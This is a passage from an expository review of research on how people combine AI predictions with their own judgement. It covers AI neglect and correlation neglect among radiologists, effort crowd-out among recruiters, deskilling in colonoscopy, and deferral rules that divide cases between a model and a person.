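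The condition requires the model's predictions to covary more with the truth than with the person's estimates, because Cov(θ − H, A) equals Cov(θ, A) − Cov(H, A). The person can measure Cov(H, A) without knowing any correct answers. A model whose predictions mostly match its user's estimates has to be very good before the user can safely rely on it, and the condition is harder to meet the better the user already is. If the person knew exactly how good the model was, the condition would no longer apply, and they could use any information in its predictions that they lacked.

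Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly human and language-model errors are correlated. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.963. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation with the smaller GPT-5-mini was 0.216. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so these figures can't be compared directly with a limit on covariance such as 0.2.

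They also tried prompts meant to make the model err differently from people, such as instructions to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason along different lines. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that one, they told the model to give an "unreasonable" forecast, opposite to what forecasters typically say, and the correlation on the social science experiments fell from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose by about a quarter. Even so, a cautious combination of the human and model forecasts had 6% less error than the best use of the human forecasts alone, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

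The ForecastBench correlation may be unreliable. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, although answering 50% to every question would score no worse than 0.25. Asking the model for unreasonable forecasts also cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. These results suggest a problem in how the data record forecasts or outcomes, which could inflate the correlation. Even with accurate data, chance would produce some correlation, because when an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, everyone is wrong in the same direction, even if they didn't make the same mistake in reasoning. The lower correlation from the social science experiments is probably more reliable.

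A correlation measured on one topic may not hold for another. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining human and model forecasts on all but one group of social science experiments, then applied it to the remaining group. The rule did as well as one fitted to the left-out group when that group covered agenda setting, but its squared error was about six times as large when the group covered attitudes to immigration. A hospital that has estimated marginal values in its chest clinic would need to estimate them again before using the same arrangement in its emergency department.

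## How people weigh a model's advice against their own judgement

Even when a model has information that its user lacks, the user benefits only by giving its advice roughly the right weight. One set of experiments on how people treat such advice found "algorithm aversion", and another found "algorithm appreciation". Both findings can be true of the same person, although they seem to conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

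### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants, who chose whether to stake money on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first study, participants played business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real past students and forecast how successful each had been compared with classmates. The model made more accurate forecasts than the participants from the same data.

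Some participants began with 15 practice cases and saw the right answer after each. By random assignment, they saw how well their own forecasts did, how well the model's did, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose to use either their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten new applicants, and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

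People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a bad detour will usually keep trusting their own sense of the traffic, but may stop using a navigation device that suggested the same detour.

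Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it either to an algorithm or to other people. The correct answer was 164. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

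weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and judged how attractive one person would find another. They also asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite preference.

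Part of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, which people usually give too little weight. Someone who hears one random stranger's estimate should generally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards it. In the photograph experiment the algorithm's advice was almost exactly right, so even people who gave it a weight of 0.45 would have done better to move further. They preferred the algorithm to other people but still gave its advice too little weight, which is AI neglect.

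Experience with the model explains much of the rest. People in the photograph task had no chance to see the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues note that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen the model's mistakes either, chose the model more often than the human forecaster. The aversion appeared only after people had seen the model err.

Logg and colleagues also found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they were experts. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Doctors and loan officers who use a predictive model meet both conditions and also see the model make mistakes, so they are more likely to start out neglecting its advice than appreciating it.

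### What the label changes

More recent work suggests that physicians may now care little whether advice is labelled "AI". *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at almost the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

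Some groups care about the source of advice. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from a nurse rather than an AI, but the label's effect was modest compared with that of whether the advice was intuitive. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell which advice an AI had written, yet 94% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. Because they were guessing who wrote it, some may have liked an answer first and then assumed it was an expert's.

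Weighing AI and human advice equally can still be a mistake. A physician who does so gives the model too little weight if it is much more accurate than the specialist. The preference for intuitive advice is also a concern, because advice that matches what people already believe is the least likely to correct an error. Judging how much weight advice deserves requires comparing it with the evidence the person already has.

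### A weight for each source

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, make this comparison with a formula from the economist David Grether. The formula uses odds, so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears when the disease is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

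log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(model's likelihood ratio)

The weight *d* applies to the person's own odds, which are what they believe before seeing the advice, including what they know about how common the disease is. The weight *b* applies to the model's evidence. If the person's signal and the model's are conditionally independent, a correct reasoner has *d* = 1 and *b* = 1. AI neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect" and use "automation bias" for the reverse. People can also overrate their own information. Moehring described to Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, a separate experiment with fact-checkers in which this outweighed AI neglect.

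Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model gives an output that is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. If the model's output and the doctor's own information are independent given whether the patient is sick, the correct odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. A doctor with *b* = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 9^0.5, or 3, instead of 9 and reaches 43%. With *b* = 0.25, the doctor reaches only 30%.

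The probability on the screen depends on the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio. If a disease affects 10% of patients and a calibrated model gives this patient a 30% probability, the odds have risen from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.9. That is evidence for the disease, although a doctor could easily read "30%" as a "no". In a clinic where 60% of patients have the disease, the same 30% would be evidence against it.

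AI neglect, which means giving a model's advice too little weight, cannot by itself make decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people weigh their own information correctly and allow for any overlap with the model's, the advice always moves their judgement in the right direction, though not far enough. If it changes their decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner would make. So when advice leads to worse decisions, people must be making some other mistake, such as giving the model too much weight or failing to notice that it repeats what they already know.

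### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone examines them. An X-ray favours the disease by 4 to 1, and the patient's history counts against it by 6 to 1. The doctor has seen both, but the model uses only the X-ray and gives a probability of 80%.

| | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After the X-ray | 4 to 1 | 80% |
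| After the X-ray and the history | 4 to 6 | 40% |
| After counting the model's 4 to 1 as well | 16 to 6 | 73% |

The doctor should put the probability of illness at 40% both before and after seeing the model's prediction, because the prediction adds no information. The model's 80% is the right probability given the X-ray alone, but the doctor has already taken the X-ray into account. A doctor who uses the prediction as an independent second opinion counts the X-ray twice and reaches 73%. If the doctor treats patients who are more likely than not to be ill, this changes a correct decision not to treat into a wrong decision to treat.

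This mistake is called correlation neglect. It does the most harm when the person's private information contradicts the evidence they share with the model, because it can lead them to follow the model when they should have overruled it. If the history had instead favoured the disease by 6 to 1, double counting would have raised the doctor's estimate from the correct 96% to 99%. The doctor would have been overconfident but would have made the same decision.

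In the X-ray example, AI neglect partly protects the doctor. The decision changes only if *b*, the weight on the model, is above about 0.29. At a weight of 0.25, the doctor ends up at 49% and still decides correctly. Training that persuaded the doctor to give the model full weight, without explaining that the model's prediction was based on the same X-ray, would make this decision worse.

Agreement between two sources is also worth less the more evidence they share. In the earlier rare-disease example, the second flag raised the probability of disease from 6.5% to 83.1% because the two flags were unrelated. If both had come from the same blood test, the probability would have stayed at 6.5%.

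### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how professionals combine a model's advice with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had received.

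For each patient, radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the model's predictions, which made it possible to estimate the weights. In one version of the experiment, radiologists waited at least two weeks before assessing a patient again, so that they would be unlikely to remember the model's predictions.

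Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. When the specialists and the radiologists make the same mistake, it counts as correct. This probably favours the radiologists over the model, but the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

The model, CheXpert (2019), was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its prediction with a radiologist's unaided reading would have beaten 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not significantly improve their readings on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18%. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that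 the model lacked.

The average effect combines gains and losses. Predictions helped when the model gave a condition a probability near zero, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the assessments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that a condition was absent. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the model than without it, so there is no sign that they put in less effort when they had its predictions.

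Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.88 and the model's a weight of 0.26. When a prediction should have led them to multiply the odds by 10, they multiplied them by only about 1.8. In the worked example with the X-ray and the history, these weights would move a doctor's estimate from 40% to almost exactly 50%.

These estimates come from a version of the formula in which radiologists treat the model's evidence as entirely new. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted two versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap with their own information, and both matched the data much less well. In all three versions, the weight on the model was between 0.25 and 0.53, well below the weight on the radiologists' own information. The evidence for AI neglect therefore doesn't depend on which version is right, although the exact weight does. Agarwal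 and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

When the model gave a case a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probability, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered it. This is the clearest sign of correlation neglect, because AI neglect could explain too small a change but not a change in the wrong direction.

When a model and its user rely on the same evidence, a prediction that would normally support a diagnosis can count against it. In a made-up case, a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has seen a patient's suspicious X-ray puts the probability at 60%. The model, which uses the same X-ray, gives 30%. Among patients with similarly suspicious X-rays, the model gives about 30% to one in five of the sick and two in five of the healthy, because it usually gives the sick ones a higher figure. Its prediction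 is therefore evidence against the condition, and the correct probability is 43%. Across all patients, however, the model gives about 30% to one in five of the sick and one in twenty of the healthy. A radiologist who relies on these overall rates treats the prediction as independent evidence and wrongly raises the probability to 86%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a prediction treated as fresh evidence pointed in the wrong direction in 23% of readings. Seeing the prediction raised the average error in those readings by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25%, the prediction was worth at least as much as it would seem to someone who ignored its overlap with what they already knew, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52%, it pointed in the right direction but was worth less than it seemed, and the average error rose by 0.032. The three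 effects almost cancel out when weighted by how common they are.

These radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the model was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that they feared liability for missing something and so reported whichever probability was higher, their own or the model's, because radiologists following that rule would never lower their estimates.

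The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals differed widely. The model's predictions improved average accuracy for 48% of the radiologists. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

A current model might well be more accurate than CheXpert, and radiologists who have worked with one for years might give its advice more weight than people did after seeing only 50 example cases. Neither change would remove the overlap, because the radiologist and the model would still be using the same X-ray.

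### When withholding a prediction is right

Amin and colleagues calculate what correlation neglect implies for models of different strengths. They treat the evidence about a case as many small, independent clues. The person and the model each have some of these clues and average them to form an estimate. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two estimates as unrelated.

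The strength of a source is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors and grows in proportion to the number of clues. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows before seeing any clues, *h* the person's precision and *m* the model's. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- model alone: 1 / (*p* + *m*)
- person with the model: 1 / *T* + 2λ*m* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*

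The first term in the last line is what the error would be if the person and the model had no clues in common. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises both because the model adds less new information and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

If *p*, *h* and *m* all equal 1, the person and the model each have an error of 0.50 alone. With an overlap of 25%, seeing the model's prediction reduces the person's error to 0.39. With an overlap of 90%, it increases the error to 0.53, even though the model is just as accurate. A perfect reasoner with the same overlap would reduce the error to 0.49, so the prediction does contain some new information. But this person loses more by double counting the overlap than they gain from the new information.

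The best arrangement depends on the overlap and on the strength of the model. With *p* and *h* still equal to 1, Amin and colleagues' formulas give these ranges for *m*:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the model is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 90% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

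When the overlap is below 50%, showing the prediction always improves the person's decisions. The cutoff is 50% because, with a weak model, each repeated clue does about as much harm as each new clue does good. Between 50% and a higher cutoff, which is 75% in this example, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. Above the higher cutoff, the person with the model is never the best choice.

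Withholding an informative prediction can therefore be right, at least until people learn to discount the part of it that repeats what they already know. The rule that free information cannot hurt holds only for a perfect reasoner, who would allow for this overlap.

Amin and colleagues conclude that, as models improve, the model alone will eventually outperform a person who keeps double counting. That conclusion requires some overlap between the person's information and the model's. If there is none, double counting does no harm, and the person's private information always improves on the model's answer. The calculation also assumes that a better model draws more clues at random from the same pool, so that the overlap stays stable as models improve. A hospital that gave its model access to clinical histories would change the pool and increase the model's overlap with what its doctors know.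 Amin and colleagues recommend the opposite, training models to predict what people miss.

The cutoff of one half also assumes that people give the model full weight. If they give it a weight of *b*, then by the same algebra the cutoff for a weak model is 1 − *b*/2. At the radiologists' weight of 0.26, a weak model would help as long as the overlap was below 87%. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to give such a model full weight but did nothing about double counting, the model would do harm at any overlap above 50%.

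## How advice changes effort, learning and skill

People who have seen a model's advice may gather less information of their own, an effect called effort crowd-out. This can make their decisions worse even when they give the advice the right weight. Over time, advice can also change what people learn from their cases and how well they work without the model.

### When advice stops a useful test

Chen and colleagues study someone who receives advice, chooses how much more evidence to gather, and then decides. The advice takes her no effort to get, but gathering evidence takes more effort the more it reduces her uncertainty. She interprets both correctly and stops when more evidence would not be worth the effort. The researchers score only the final decision, because organisations often judge decisions without seeing the effort behind them.

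In one model of a doctor who receives advice, the advice provably never lowers the average quality of her final decision if a case has only two possible states, such as sick or healthy. The doctor tests until she is sure enough either way, and how sure she needs to be doesn't depend on her initial belief. If the advice leaves her short of that point, she tests until she reaches it, as she would have done without advice. If the advice takes her past that point, she is already surer than testing would have made her.

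When there are three possible states, advice can answer one of the user's questions and remove her reason for asking another. In the paper's example, a treatment helps severe patients a lot, helps mild patients a little, and harms a third group. Leaving a patient untreated always scores zero.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Chance of treatment without advice | Chance of treatment with advice |
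|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Average payoff per patient | | | 0.364 | 0.300 |

Without advice, treating everyone would lose an average of 1.2 per patient, so the doctor runs tests and treats about 23% of patients. With advice, the AI tells her for certain whether a patient is severe. If so, she treats. If not, the patient has a one-in-three chance of being mild and a two-in-three chance of being harmed by treatment, so treating without more tests would lose an average of 1.67 (1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 3). Tests could still identify the mild patients, but each gains only 1 from treatment, which is too little to justify the testing needed to find them. She therefore runs no tests on this group and treats nobody in it. Before the advice, the same tests were worth running because they could also find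 severe patients, who gain 3 each.

The advice adds 0.043 per patient to decision quality by catching every severe case and 0.026 by preventing harmful treatments, but it loses 0.133 because mild patients go untreated. Decision quality falls by 18%, although the doctor has made no mistake. She no longer runs the tests, which cost her 0.244 per patient, so her payoff net of testing costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Teaching her to read the AI's output better wouldn't help. The hospital would have to make the tests cheaper for her or require them.

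The effort that advice saves does not always make up for worse decisions. Chen and colleagues use a different formula for the effort of gathering evidence to construct a case in which advice leaves the decision-maker worse off, even after counting the effort she saves.

Making the advice more informative can lower decision quality before raising it. In another of their examples, the average payoff is 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with a rough signal and 5.72 when the advice reveals the true state. The rough signal discourages people from gathering evidence but isn't good enough to replace what they would have found. A hospital can check for this problem by recording which follow-up tests doctors order with and without the model, as well as their final decisions.

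### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The guarantee for two states assumes that someone who is already nearly certain needs less effort to become certain. But many real checks take the same effort however sure the person already is. For example, phoning a former employer takes a recruiter just as long whether they are 60% or 90% sure about a candidate.

Dell'Acqua analyses checks of this kind in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The person in the earlier example can always find the right answer by working through a case, but this is not worth the effort if the AI's advice is right at least 75% of the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, this person works through every case and gets every answer right. If it improves to 85%, they accept its advice and get 15% of the answers wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though there are only two possible answers.

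To test this idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could score each decision against a measured result. Each recruiter worked with either no AI or one of three AIs, assigned at random, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The figures below cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check and adjust for differences between recruiters.

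| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The main finding is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, but the evidence is weak. The two groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which is well within chance. The difference was clearer on the measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

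The difference in effort is more convincing, though it isn't quite the one the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer but didn't open significantly more sections of the application. The 75% group's rate of agreement with the AI is also strangely low. Someone who is right 72% of the time and ignores an AI that is right 75% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases if their errors were unrelated. Either these recruiters deliberately went against the AI or there is a problem with the measure.

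A more basic objection, made by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more than either group of recruiters. The recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Those who used the worse AI spent extra time but only matched that AI's own accuracy of 75%. Dell’Acqua's model assumes that effort always finds the right answer, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. For this task, a firm would do better to let the better AI decide than to install the worse one to keep its recruiters alert. Choosing a weaker AI makes sense only where careful people can outperform the stronger one.

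Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some", so Collins doubts that anyone can tell which difference mattered. Popular accounts have also overstated the result. The recruiters without AI had the lowest accuracy, but in a passage that Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

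Evidence from other jobs is mixed. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took slightly longer with predictions than without, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that fact-checkers put in less effort when they had predictions.

### Learning from outcomes

Bad advice would do less harm if people noticed from the results that it was bad. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physicians saw each patient's label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the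 drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
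| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians gave an effective drug to more of the patients the AI had labelled "high sensitivity", so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. The labels had therefore helped produce a difference that would make the AI seem right to anyone who compared only the two groups' overall recovery rates. The correct comparison is between the treated patients in each group, and the drug cured 70% of them in both.

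That can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. There, physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective. They seem to have counted the patients who recovered after treatment without considering how many recovered untreated.

The first mistake is easier to excuse than the second. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points through luck, so the results could not rule out a real difference between the groups. Someone who initially trusted the AI therefore had some reason to keep trusting it. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Luck alone would rarely make the recovery rates of these two groups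 differ by more than about 24 points, yet the average ratings implied gaps of 47 and 68 points.

The experiments also don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because every label came from an AI and there were no labels from another source for comparison. In the first experiment, physicians' stated trust in the AI had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug. An earlier study by Vinas and co-authors found the same pattern among lay people with labels that weren't described as AI-based. With a real disease, physicians would also know something about the patient's history and how the drug works, which might make them quicker to question a label.

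Berger and colleagues see feedback as a promising way to improve human-AI teams. These physicians got feedback on every patient, but only for the treatment they had chosen, and the label had already influenced that choice. They would probably have learned more from a running table of recovery rates by label and treatment than from sixty separate results.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the colon with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was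 introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The study compares two periods, and every centre adopted the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier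 workloads might explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, which suggests that doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

The Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result in their reply to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They also noted that if doctors get worse at working without AI during a trial of AI, the comparison between the two arms will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

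A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
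| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and co-authors in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might keep searching less widely on days without it, then return to old habits after stopping AI use altogether. Three months also seems too short for someone with decades of experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma, so a change in habits is the more plausible explanation for the Polish result, if AI caused it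 at all.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval makes a lasting fall in detection as large as the Polish one unlikely, but still allows a fall of about five percentage points. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

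Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill, though the little evidence available is reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), cites only the Polish study as evidence that established doctors lose skill, and concludes that the size and duration of any effect remain unknown.

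### Telling lost effort from lost ability

A fall in effort and a fall in ability can look the same in a single measurement, but people recover from them differently once the tool is removed. Someone who has only been trying less can recover as soon as they have a reason to try. A habit of searching less widely may take some weeks of ordinary work to fade. Lost ability returns only with practice or retraining, if at all.

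A study could separate reduced effort from lost skill by giving AI to some doctors and not others for a year, instead of assigning its use by date. It would then remove the AI and test everyone immediately and again some months later, offering half of them a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus restored the AI group's performance at once, the problem was effort. If that group still lagged months later despite the bonus, its doctors had probably lost some skill.

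If doctors are trying less, a hospital could reward careful searching or have them answer before they see the AI's output. If they have lost ability, they would need regular practice without AI, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend along with separate audits of performance with and without it. Lost ability is also the greater threat to complementarity. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person could add to the model only because they got 10 cases right that the model got wrong. A doctor who has stopped trying could still get those 10 right by making the effort, but effort wouldn't be enough for one who has lost the skill.

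## Dividing cases between the model and the person

Most people in the experiments so far saw a model's advice on every case before deciding. Much of what went wrong came from that arrangement. People counted shared evidence twice, gave good advice too little weight or stopped looking for evidence themselves. Instead of showing people advice, an organisation can let the model decide some cases alone and give the rest to a person, or have the two answer separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule.

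To compare the options, suppose a person and a model each judge the same yes-or-no cases, half of them routine and half unusual, and their errors are independent. The person is right on 70% of both kinds. The model is right on 95% of the routine cases and 65% of the unusual ones, or 80% overall.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Human judgements per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 70% | 100 |
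| Model decides | 80% | 0 |
| Person decides after seeing the model's answer | 78.8% | 100 |
| Model decides routine cases, person decides unusual ones | 82.5% | 50 |
| Both answer separately, and a second person settles disagreements | 82.6% | 138 |

When the person and the model disagree in this example, the advised person adopts the model's answer 60% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. Dividing the cases does almost as well as bringing in a second person and takes far less human work. But somebody has to know in advance which cases are unusual and whether the model or the person does better on them.

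### Deferral

Researchers call dividing cases in this way deferral. Since the 1950s they have studied models that decline a case when their confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) pointed out that this rule ignores how well the person will do on the declined cases. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the kind without pigment. If doctors are even worse at spotting that kind, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

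A deferral rule handles a new case in three steps:

1. Estimate the expected loss if the model decides.
2. Estimate the expected loss if the person decides, using their record on similar cases, and add the cost of their time.
3. Send the case to whichever has the lower expected loss.

Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 10 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, and the model gives a patient a 30% probability of disease. The model would treat, with an expected loss of 0.7. On similar patients, doctors missed the disease in 2% of cases and treated needlessly in 25%, an expected loss of 0.45. If a doctor's time counts as a further loss of 0.1 per case, the doctor should decide, because the total is 0.55, but if it counts as 0.3, the total is 0.75 and the model should decide.

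The rule has to assign each patient to the model or the doctor before the doctor has seen the patient, so it can't use the doctor's private information about that patient. It can only learn that doctors tend to do well on patients with similar records.

The simplest way to build such a rule is to train the model as usual, train a second program to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train the model and the rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the program's loss is

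−log *q*(correct answer) − *r* × log *q*(defer)

Here *q* is the probability the program gives to each option, and *r* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough program, *q* for each answer becomes proportional to the chance that the answer is correct, and *q* for "defer" becomes proportional to the chance that the person is right. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the person has an 80% chance of being right, the program gives 39% to that answer and 44% to "defer", so it defers.

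Training the model together with the rule that assigns cases helps most when the model is too simple to do well everywhere. If the person handles one group of patients perfectly, the model can specialise in the others. In 200 simulated trials with a linear model, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training method beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). The model learned its answers only from the cases the person got wrong, and the advantage disappeared when it also tried to fit the cases the person got right. Joint training also helped when data were scarce: with 2,000 training images, the model and person together reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% with separate training. In spotting offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well. A hospital with a powerful model and plenty of data may therefore lose little by training the model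 and the rule separately.

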